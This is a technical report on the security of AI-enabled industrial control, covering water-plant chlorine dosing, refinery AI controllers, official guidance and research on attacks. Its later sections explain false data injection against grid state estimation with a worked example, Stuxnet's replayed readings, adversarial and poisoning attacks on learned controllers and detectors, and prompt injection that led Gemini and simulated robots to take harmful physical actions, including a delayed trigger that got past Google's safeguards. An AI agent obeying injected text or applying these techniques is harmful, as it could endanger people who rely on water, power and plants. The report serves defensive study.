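# Security of AI-enabled automated control systems: hijacking, human approval and incident response

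## What an AI-enabled control system is and where AI makes its decisions

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment and processes, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the breakers of a power grid. Engineers have automated such equipment with fixed rules for decades. An AI-enabled control system has at least one AI component that recommends, makes or carries out control decisions. Owners usually add AI because the process is too complex for fixed rules, or because operators spend much of their time adjusting it by hand. Securing such a system means guarding against both deliberate attacks and unauthorised actions that the AI takes without any attack.

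### The control loop

A hypothetical water-treatment plant adds chlorine to kill germs. Its operators want 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L) of chlorine to remain in the water as it leaves the plant, so that germs do not return in the pipes. Too little chlorine leaves people exposed to disease, and far too much can harm them directly.

The system uses a loop to hold that target. A sensor, here a chlorine analyser, measures the concentration at the outlet. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint (the target value) and calculates a correction. An actuator, here a dosing pump, carries out the correction. The process then responds as the chlorine mixes in and some of it reacts with organic matter and disappears. After a delay, the analyser measures what is left, and the loop repeats.

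The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. Many PLCs run a rule known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. If *e* is the setpoint minus the reading, the controller's output is

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*

The three constants weight the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. When the analyser shows 1.3 mg/L, the error is 0.2 mg/L and the pump speeds up. The pump would speed up even if the analyser were wrong and the water actually held 1.5 mg/L.

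Operators monitor and control the plant through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. Its screens show readings, alarms and setpoints, and a database called a historian records them over time. Someone who changes a setpoint on a screen changes what the controllers that follow it do, without operating the equipment directly.

AI can enter the loop at two heights. It can choose the setpoint and leave the older controller to chase it, or it can take the controller's place and move the actuator itself. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, took the first route with the cooling plants of two commercial sites. (Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding good results, in this case low energy use.) Every five minutes their software read 50 measurements and sampled 100,000 possible combinations of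 setpoints and on/off commands. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the values that had to stay within limits. Where a value had an upper limit *L*, the software discarded any combination for which

*μ* + *ασ* > *L*

Here *μ* is the networks' average prediction, *σ* is how much they disagree and *α* sets the level of caution. The software usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. The building's own control system then checked the choice and could alter it. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter keeps the building within its limits only if the predictions are right. Those predictions are based on sensor readings.

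### Which AI sits where in a plant

Engineers use the Purdue model to divide a plant's systems into levels, from field devices at the bottom to the office network at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, matches uses of AI to these levels.

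| Level | What sits there | In the water plant | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | Mostly a source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA and operator screens | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
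| 3 | Supervision of the site | Historian | Models that forecast maintenance or advise operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Maintenance tickets, email | Language models and agents for office workflow; analysis of combined plant and office data |

Predictive machine learning, which turns numbers into other numbers, belongs mostly to levels 0 to 3. Language models belong mostly to the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

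Actual products fit these levels less neatly. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa puts its control AI on a separate station at "Level 2.5/3" that exchanges data with the plant's control system, according to PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025). Honeywell's control-room assistant, which uses language models, advises operators and, in pilots, predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant*. Each such link creates a path between levels that the plant's designers may once have kept apart. CISA and its partners therefore prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI no persistent access back in. This works well for an AI that only advises, but an AI that is meant to change a dose needs some access to the network.

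### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

In the most cautious mode, the AI recommends a change and a person makes it by hand. In the second, the AI can make the change itself, but the system holds the proposed action at an approval gate until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. In the third, the AI acts without waiting for approval, while people supervise and can step in. One plant may use all three modes for different equipment.

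Between 2016 and 2018, Google's AI for data-centre cooling went from recommending settings to controlling the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) attributes the change to operators, who found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision and asked whether they could get the energy savings without the manual work. In the later system, a cloud-based AI read thousands of sensors every five minutes and sent its chosen actions to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some energy savings for safety. There will be similar pressure to remove the manual work wherever AI advice is frequent and usually good.

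The longest well-described case of AI moving valves directly comes from ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators of one distillation column there were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes because conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady and also make full use of waste heat. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant, described the project in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. The team trained the AI on a simulator and trained it further whenever its behaviour was hard to explain. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, the AI controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns still active.

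The AI controlled the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used about 40% less steam over the following year than manual control had, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. These figures come from the seller and its customer, who chose the column because it was hard to run and compared the AI with adjustment by hand. They are still good evidence that such control can last in routine production. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35 days, nervous operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. This matters more for security than the performance figures do, because an operator who sees a strange valve movement cannot easily tell whether the AI has found a better way to run the column or has been compromised.

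AI has since been used to control larger units. ENEOS (2024) reported that an AI had run a crude-oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2024, tracking 24 key factors and adjusting 13 valves at once. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI programs were directly controlling gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, though the detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa calls these programs agents, but they are reinforcement-learning controllers that work on numbers. From here on, this report uses "agent" in its now more common sense of an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

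AI also controls chlorine dosing at water treatment plants. K-water, South Korea's state water company, has equipped 43 large plants with AI. In the slides *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, Shin (2025) describes models trained on one to three years of plant data that recalculate control values, including the chlorine injection rate, every one to five minutes. Shin describes the operation as fully autonomous. But according to Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진*, K-water was still using its AI functions to assist people in May 2026 and hoped to reach full autonomy within four years. Both accounts may be accurate, since dosing could be almost autonomous in a plant that people still run. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in setting chemical rates at K-water's pilot plant as minimal.

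It is hard to say how common AI-enabled control is by late 2026, because surveys group very different kinds of AI together. In a Cisco and Sapio Research survey of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers, 61% of the organisations had AI in live operations (RCR Wireless, 2026), but that figure counts AI of any kind, and only 20% called their use mature. Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing* gives a narrower figure, with 18% of respondents reporting "physical AI" or closed-loop systems, compared with 42% for machine learning.

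Specialised numerical AI already seems to run selected pieces of equipment alone, while language-model agents in industry mostly advise. The five agents that Emerson (2026) launched in July for power and water plants recommend actions and leave control to the operator. In October, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that would "recommend or initiate" corrective actions, with people keeping the critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. This caution is supported by a test at the Swedish institute RISE, where none of the AI models monitoring a simulated timber dryer noticed that a moisture sensor was drifting, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*.

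### Why office security does not carry over

An attack on an automated control system can cause physical harm that cannot be undone, such as a refinery fire or people drinking contaminated water. Detecting an intrusion the next morning may therefore be far too late in a plant, even if it would be tolerable in an office, which can often restore lost files from a backup.

Timing and old equipment make control systems harder to secure. A control loop must act within its cycle, which may be minutes for chlorine dosing and fractions of a second for a turbine, so a security check that delays a command can itself cause damage. CISA and its partners warn that AI may be too slow for such deadlines, and that when AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators know about it. Plants also keep controllers for decades, often because replacing one means stopping production, and many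 of these devices date from a time when anyone on the plant network was trusted.

Security priorities also differ. Office security often starts with confidentiality, while a plant puts safety first, which requires readings and commands to be correct and to arrive. A stranger who altered the chlorine level in a town's water could poison its residents, a far greater harm than most people would suffer if the stranger only read the level. Even a standard defense such as locking a suspicious account can be dangerous if the account belongs to the only operator on shift.

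### The joint guidance of December 2025

The CISA guidance is the main official attempt to deal with AI under these conditions. CISA wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre, in partnership with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The voluntary guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and agents in critical infrastructure, though the agencies say owners can also apply it to older statistical and rule-based automation.

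The agencies organise their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff who can still run the plant without it.
2. Consider whether a given use of AI in OT is justified at all, and what it means for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance: clear responsibilities, testing away from the live plant, and compliance with regulation.
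4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, among them monitoring, a way back to conventional or manual control, and an incident response plan that covers the AI.

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. Safety here means protecting people and property from physical harm by the equipment. The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. This advice is expert judgement, and the agencies give no failure rates to support it. They also don't distinguish safety decisions from ordinary operating ones.

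### The water plant's agent

Suppose the invented water plant installs an agent. Each hour the agent reads the sensors, the laboratory's notes and the open maintenance tickets, and sets the chlorine dose. The PLC drives the pump to deliver that dose. The target is still 1.5 mg/L in the water leaving the plant, but the dose must be higher because the water uses up some chlorine before it leaves. If it uses up 0.6 mg/L, the right dose is 2.1 mg/L, and at a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour the pump must deliver 2.1 kilograms of chlorine an hour.

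A numerical model like K-water's could do that calculation, but sensors miss some relevant information. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* gives the example of a coming rise in load that the operator expects but the AI cannot detect. In the invented plant, a laboratory note may warn that storm water is coming, or a ticket may record that a technician has taken an analyser out for calibration and that its readings will be invalid until noon. An agent built on a language model can use both the note and the ticket, so it can make better decisions than one that uses only sensor readings.

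The agent also reads text that many people can write, including outside contractors, and this text can carry prompt injection, which is wording that the AI wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent so connects the tickets on the business network to a pump at level 0. Its operators can have it advise, hold its proposals at an approval gate or let it act alone. They can also keep a safety instrumented system, a separate control system used only to bring the process to a safe state when it crosses its limits. If a wrong dose can make people ill, setting the dose looks very much like one of the safety decisions that the agencies would keep away from a language model. The plant's managers could answer that it is routine optimisation as long as something else reliably stops a dangerous dose.

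## How false measurements and corrupted data mislead a controller

A controller acts on readings, so false readings can make it cause harm even when it works as designed. Suppose the water plant's chlorine analyser starts to read 0.5 mg/L too low. The water leaving the plant holds 1.5 mg/L, but the agent receives a reading of 1.0. It calculates that the water is using up 1.1 mg/L of chlorine instead of 0.6, and raises the dose from 2.1 to 2.6 mg/L. The true level climbs to 2.0 mg/L while the reading settles at 1.5, so the operators' screen shows the plant on target.

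If a sensor's error is a constant *b*, a controller that holds the reading at the setpoint *r* holds the true value at *r* − *b*. With a setpoint of 1.5 mg/L or lower, an analyser that read 1.5 mg/L too high would lead the controller to leave no chlorine in the water. A better controller would only reach the wrong value sooner and hold it more steadily.

Intruders already tamper with readings, mostly in crude ways. In May 2026 Sean Lyngaas of CNN reported that hackers, whom US officials suspected of being Iranian, had accessed fuel-tank gauges that were online without passwords at petrol stations in several states. In some cases they changed the displayed readings but not the actual fuel levels. Nobody is known to have been harmed, but a false reading could in theory hide a leak. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists*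 (2025) describes another incident, in which a manipulated tank gauge set off false alarms at an oil and gas company.

Each of these gauges could mislead people because they had little to compare it with. A power grid has hundreds of meters with overlapping readings, which its software checks against each other.

### False readings that agree with each other

A power grid's control centre cannot measure everything directly, so it uses meter readings to calculate the grid's most likely condition, a process called state estimation. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can introduce errors of any size into the estimate without being detected by the standard check for bad readings.

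Let *x* be a list of the *n* unknown quantities that describe the grid and *z* a list of the *m* meter readings. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *H* is a table of numbers (a matrix) that depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, and *e* contains the meters' small random errors. There are more readings than unknowns, so the software looks for the estimate *x̂* that fits all of them best:

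*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

The matrix *W* gives accurate meters more weight. The software then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the size of this gap exceeds a threshold, the software concludes that at least one reading is bad.

Now suppose an attacker adds false amounts *a* to the readings and chooses them so that *a* = *Hc*, where *c* is any set of errors the attacker would like to introduce. Putting *z* + *Hc* into the formula gives a new estimate of *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

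(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This is the old residual. If the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is.

This can happen with only three flow meters. Two pipes join into one. The first two meters measure the flow in each incoming pipe, and the third measures the combined flow. The unknowns are the two incoming flows, so the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true readings are 10, 5 and 15.

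| Readings | Best-fitting readings | Size of residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 15 | 10, 5, 15 | 0 | Passes |
| 12, 5, 15 | 11.33, 4.33, 15.67 | 1.15 | Caught |
| 12, 5, 17 | 12, 5, 17 | 0 | Passes |

When an attacker changes only the first reading to 12, the readings no longer add up. If the meters' random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of about 0.2 would give one false alarm in 20 checks, and the residual of 1.15 is nearly six times that. However, the best fit differs from each reading by 0.67, so the operators can tell that some meter is wrong but not which one. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 17, the attack is *c* = (2, 0) and *a* = (2, 0, 2), and the false readings add up. A plant that dosed chlorine in proportion to the third meter would then add 13% too much.

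The attacker needs to know *H* and either control enough meters or alter their readings before the software uses them. Liu and colleagues proved that any *m* − *n* + 1 meters are always enough, which means any two of the three in the example and more than 800 of the 1,122 in their largest simulated grid. An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer. Putting a chosen error into one chosen quantity took 10 meters in most cases, and at the grid's weakest point 4 meters were enough to introduce some undetected error. With control of a random 30% of the meters, an attacker had about a 60% chance of finding any workable attack in the largest grid, and about 10% in one with 490 meters.

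Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both requirements are hard to meet, since power companies protect their grid configurations and meters. The linear model also makes the attack look easier than it is. In the full equations for alternating current, readings are a nonlinear function *h*(*x*) of the grid's state, and the attacker must add *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*) to them, which changes whenever the grid's condition does. The attacker therefore needs more knowledge, but the attack is still possible. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) describes a way to construct such attacks by dividing the grid into attacked and untouched zones. These attacks can corrupt the estimate whether the controller that uses it is a fixed rule or an AI.

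### How Stuxnet hid an attack from operators

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, made false readings agree in a simpler way, by playing back old ones. The plant had no AI, but the case remains the best-documented example of false measurements that misled operators, alarms and control software together.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two versions of the Stuxnet malware. The earlier one attacked the controllers that protected the plant's centrifuges from high gas pressure. Its code sat between the plant's control program and the electrical signals from the sensors. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and the pressure rose. The control-room screens, the alarm software and the plant's own control program all received the recording. The control program kept running normally,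 although its commands no longer reached the valves.

Smaller pressure controllers should still have opened the relief valves. Langner believes, but is not certain, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of their pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. The attackers probably wanted to make the centrifuges wear out early, since destroying hundreds at once would have exposed the attack.

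Replayed readings pass a consistency check because they were consistent when the malware recorded them, so the attacker needs no equivalent of *H*. But the attacker has to replace every reading that could reveal the attack, while false data injection may require tampering with only a few meters.

Langner shows that the later version of Stuxnet, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, did not replay readings, contrary to many accounts. It suspended the control program for up to an hour, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Because centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, the frozen values looked right even as the machines slowed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120. Staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. How much damage either version did is still unclear, because nobody has established how many controllers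 it infected.

Both versions relied on detailed knowledge of the plant, which most attackers still lack, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The same article describes fast16, malware with core components from 2005 that corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery. Engineers using the simulation software got wrong answers and no sign of a fault. Such attacks could matter more now that companies train controllers on simulators, as ENEOS did, because an AI would learn from the wrong answers. Simulators that check an AI's proposed actions also depend on accurate readings, since they start from the measured state of the plant.

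### Small errors chosen to mislead a learned model

A PID controller's response to a false reading is easy to predict from its three constants. A neural network's response may not be, and an attacker can search for the small changes that affect it most. These are called adversarial inputs. The simplest method uses the gradient, which tells how strongly the output responds to each input. It changes the readings *s* by

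*η* = *δ* sign(∇ₛ*J*)

where *J* scores how far the change pushes the controller towards its worst action and *δ* is the largest change allowed to any reading. A stronger method takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested both the one-step and many-step attacks on a simulated local power network with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning set the inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries once an hour to keep every voltage within 5% of the nominal value while wasting little power. Without an attack, there were 650 voltage violations over 50 simulated days. The one-step attack raised that to 3,000 and the many-step attack to 5,437, although the many-step attack pushed fewer than half of the readings to the limit.

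Chung and Zhang then trained new controllers on readings altered by the attacks. A controller trained against the one-step attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the stronger one. A controller trained against the stronger attack had no violations under either attack, and it did slightly better than the original controller when there was no attack.

This is an impressive result, but the test was narrow. The simulated attacker knew the whole model, which few real attackers would. The attacks were also not very subtle. They could shift a voltage reading by 10% of the nominal value, which is the full width of the permitted band, so a voltage at the bottom of the band could appear to be at the top. Chung and Zhang did not put a consistency check like the grid's between the meters and the controller, which might have caught many of the changes. They also tested the controllers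 with the same attack settings used in training, so zero violations does not mean protection against a larger or different attack.

An attacker may not need full knowledge of the model, however. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who has only recordings of a robot task done safely. The attacker trains a substitute model on the recordings, uses it to search for harmful input changes, and applies those changes to the real controller's inputs. In a factory or waterworks, an attacker might use the data historian's records in the same way, which is a reason to restrict who can read them even though reading them doesn't affect the process.

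Attackers can also mislead the learned models used to detect attacks. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing system from real industrial hardware and trained attack software to disturb it slightly at well-chosen moments, which wore out equipment and spoiled the product. They tested five kinds of neural-network detector and measured recall, the share of attacks each one caught. Recall fell by 17–28% when the attack software had no information about the detectors, by 29–69% when it had some and by up to 99.95% when it had full information. They did not test detectors based on physical laws, so the results may not apply to those.

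### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from and can leave the live readings alone until later. Anomaly detectors are particularly vulnerable because they usually learn what is normal from plant records and raise an alarm when something differs. If the training data includes records of an attack labelled "normal", the detector may not raise an alarm when a similar attack occurs.

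Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how different amounts of poisoned training data affect anomaly detectors. They used records from SWaT, a small-scale water treatment plant built for research. The plant has six treatment stages, and its 51 sensors and actuators recorded seven days of normal operation and four days under attack, according to *SRLR* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks against PLCs. Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on normal records, then retrained them after adding attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the originals. In other runs, they instead added random noise to some of the normal records. They scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real. The table gives the lowest score across all the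 poisoned versions for seven of the detectors.

| Detector | How it judges a record | F1, clean training data | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Neural network that reconstructs short sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares it with its nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Compares angles to its nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| K-nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
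| Support vector machine | One boundary around the normal records | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | Fit to the main patterns in all the records | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The four most accurate detectors in the table were also the most fragile. When attack records made up 1% of the training data, these detectors' scores fell to between 0.31 and 0.44. Three of the four compare a new record with its closest matches in the training data, so a few attack records are enough to give a later attack a close match. The three least accurate detectors rely on broad patterns, which so few records hardly change. The random noise had little effect on any detector, though Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level.

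The experiment probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so an attack record in the training data could come from almost the same moment as one in the test data. A real attacker could rarely plant such a close copy of a future attack. In another respect the test was too easy, because the researchers set every alarm threshold using clean, correctly labelled data, which a plant with corrupted records might not have. The ranking is still useful to buyers, because a vendor's accuracy figures on clean data would have led them to choose exactly the wrong detectors.

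Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which leaves a model's behaviour normal until a particular trigger appears. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies this in mobile robots. The attacker adds a visual trigger to a small fraction of the training images but cannot change the rest of the robot's training or its other sensors. Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor because the test data would not contain the trigger.

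Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to shift what a detector treats as normal. Suppose the water plant has a detector that raises an alarm when the analyser's reading is more than 0.1 mg/L from the value it predicts, and the plant retrains it every month on recent data. An attacker who shifts the analyser by 0.05 mg/L a month never sets off the alarm, and after ten months the reading is 0.5 mg/L off. Alarms that add up small deviations can catch this, but only if they compare readings with a reference that retraining does not change. CISA and its partners warn about data poisoning, but they also advise owners to update their models continuously with new plant data to improve accuracy. That advice is sensible too, but a plant that follows it needs to verify the new data before training on it.

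### Drift that looks like an attack

Models need retraining because they become less accurate as conditions move away from their training data. This is called model drift. It can occur without an attacker, and it can look just like an attack in the readings.

Suppose the water plant starts drawing from a different river, whose water uses up 1.0 mg/L of chlorine instead of 0.6. At the old dose of 2.1 mg/L, the analyser reads 1.1 where the model predicts 1.5. The analyser would also read 1.1 if the river were the same and an attacker had subtracted 0.4 from the signal. In the first case, the plant should raise the dose and retrain the model. In the second, raising the dose would put too much chlorine in the water, and retraining would make the model predict the false readings.

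Building control has the same problem. *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection* (2025) created its examples of attacks on heating and cooling systems by relabelling data on ordinary faults, including a biased temperature sensor, a dirty coil and a stuck damper. This is reasonable, since an attacker could cause similar effects, but a detector trained on such data can only show that something is abnormal. Operators still have to find out whether anyone caused it deliberately. The abnormality may also go unnoticed, as the RISE test with the drifting moisture sensor showed.

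A technician at the water plant could check the analyser in minutes with a hand-held chlorine test. A result of 1.1 mg/L would mean that the water had changed, and 1.5 mg/L would mean that the analyser was wrong. The test would not show whether a fault or an attacker had caused the wrong reading.

### What the defences leave open

The hand-held test works because it does not share a cable, a controller or a calibration with the analyser, an advantage any independent sensor has. Communications of the ACM describes a research team in Iran that put extra sensors directly on a gas compressor and trained a neural network to recognise the machine's normal behaviour. The system was designed for cases where replayed data make the control network look healthy, and in tests it detected attacks early enough for operators to respond. The neural network could still drift or learn from poisoned data. CISA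 and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. These checks cost little, but if someone tests the water only once a shift, a false reading may go unnoticed for hours.

Adding sensors does not help if the attacker can alter those too. In the three-meter example, protecting any two meters stops false data injection completely, because two true readings are enough to work out both flows. A grid operator likewise needs to protect only enough meters to determine the state of the grid from their readings alone. For the largest grid that Liu and colleagues simulated, that would still be about 300 meters.

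A sensor can authenticate its readings by attaching a cryptographic code to each one, which lets the receiver detect changes made in transit. But a valid code only proves that the reading came from the sensor unaltered. If an attack miscalibrates the sensor, as Stuxnet probably did, the sensor will attach valid codes to false readings. Authentication also fails if the attacker controls the computer that checks the codes, and many old industrial devices cannot produce them.

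A code with a time stamp would expose replayed readings. Another defence against replay is dynamic watermarking, in which the controller adds a small, secret random variation to its commands. The variation should then show up in the true measurements but be missing from a recording. It also disturbs the process, so a stronger watermark makes replay easier to detect but control less accurate. *DynaMark* (2025), which applies the method to machine tools, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's strength. An attacker who can read the commands inside the controller, as Stuxnet's code could, might add the right variation to the false readings.

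Physical plausibility checks compare readings with what is physically possible. If the water plant adds 2.1 mg/L of chlorine and the incoming water contains none, a steady reading of 2.4 must be wrong. But a reading of 1.0 could be right, because storm water might have used up the other 1.1. The check catches an analyser that reads far too high but misses one that reads moderately too low, the error that leads to overdosing. Tighter limits would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms in bad weather. No plausibility check can catch false data that satisfy the equations it uses.

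The water plant's agent also reads the laboratory's notes, which could help it detect a false reading. If the analyser suggests that the water is suddenly using up more chlorine and nobody has noted a storm that would explain it, the agent could ask for a manual test before raising the dose. But an attacker who can both alter the analyser and write notes could report a storm that never happened, making the false reading seem plausible.

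## How hidden instructions hijack a language-model agent

Prompt injection is text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Unlike a false reading, which gives a controller wrong information about the state of the plant, it can change what the controller tries to do. The attacker does not have to touch a sensor or log in to the control network.

### Why a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

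Most control equipment keeps data and instructions separate, so even a wrong reading from the chlorine analyser cannot become part of the PLC's program.

A language model works from one long text, called its context, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the agent has fetched. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, traces prompt injection to this design. Developers put markers around fetched documents, but the model still processes everything as a single sequence. Training can teach it to favour the developer's instructions over a document's, but this learned tendency is not enforced the way a password or file permission is. Injected text can still influence the model's next words and sometimes overrides the real instructions. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*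 (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that markers and warnings make attacks harder without removing the weakness.

Even a perfect marker would not solve the problem, because an agent often should act on what it reads. When a ticket at the water plant includes a note that an analyser's readings are invalid until noon, the agent should stop using them. That note is both a fact about the analyser and, in effect, an instruction to the agent. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and found that many defences and tests overlook them.

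### From a maintenance ticket to the pump

Suppose an outside contractor, or someone using the contractor's account, writes a ticket that contains an injected instruction. At the start of its hourly run, the agent calls a tool that fetches the open tickets. The surrounding software copies their text into the model's context, which already holds the plant's own instruction about the chlorine target.

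The model then produces a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to give it, such as a dose of 2.6 mg/L. The software carries out the call with the agent's own access rights. The new dose reaches the PLC, which speeds up the pump. The PLC has no reason to refuse, since the command came from a program with permission to send it. The attacker only ever had permission to write tickets. (Any access the agent has beyond its task widens the damage an attacker can do this way.)

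The result of the tool call goes back into the context, and the loop continues. If the agent keeps notes from one hour to the next, the attacker's text can remain in them after someone has closed the ticket.

Agents may soon be able to reach many more machines. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a common driver layer, released in preview by Anthropic in August 2026, through which agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device. Zhu and Cai reviewed the public evidence and found better support for the claim that agents are gaining ways to act than for the claim that anyone can verify those actions.

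### The calendar invitations that opened a flat's windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that injected text could control physical devices through a commercial product. The researchers attacked assistants built on Google's Gemini models, using their own accounts and a flat in Tel Aviv. They put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it fetched the titles along with everything else in the calendar. Gemini later opened the flat's window shutters, switched on the boiler and controlled the lights.

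According to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), the text injected into the invitation instructed Gemini to wait until the user typed an ordinary word such as "thanks" before acting, which got around Google's existing safeguards. The action then seemed to follow from something the user had said. A similar delay at the water plant could put hours between the ticket and the dose change, and an operator looking for the cause might never open the ticket.

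The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, including the three on smart homes, and rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse. They rated opening the windows as critical, partly because a burglar could climb in. Google's Andy Wen told WIRED that malicious hackers had not used the flaws and that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers answered that some of the attacks also worked through email subjects and document titles. That answer is weaker for the smart-home attacks, which their own summary of attack routes lists under calendar invitations.

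Nassi and colleagues reported the flaws in February 2025. Google then extended its requirement for user confirmation to risky operations, including control of devices. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed classifiers, models that look for malicious instructions in content before Gemini uses it. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences were robust, but published no success rates. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a somewhat different set of defences would make the attacks "unlikely" instead of "very likely". They based that estimate on a scoring scheme for the attacker's skill, equipment and time, and did not test it.

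### How one robot's input misled its teammates

A plant may eventually use several agents, for example one each for dosing, pumping and filtration. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) examines what happens to a team of agents when an attacker reaches only one of them. It reports 252 runs in a simulated kitchen, where robots had jobs such as putting bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini planned the work and chose the robots' actions.

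The researchers inserted hostile text into the task itself or into a robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall. In most runs, they were trying to make the robot break a mug and an egg. They measured attack success as the share of the harmful actions the robots completed.

With a single robot, a bare order to break the two objects succeeded 50% of the time when it was in the task and 20% when it was in the observations, so the model could evidently distinguish the task from the observations to some degree. But that gap disappeared when the text gave a plausible reason. A notice that the objects were contaminated succeeded 60% of the time in the task and 70% in the observations.

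Longer attacks succeeded less often. The researchers also tried to make the robot put a knife in a microwave oven and close the door, which took four steps in order. Averaged over three wordings, attacks through the observations succeeded 63% of the time on the two breakages but only 15% of the time on the four-step sequence. The difficulty of longer attacks does little to protect the water plant, because a wrong dose takes only one step.

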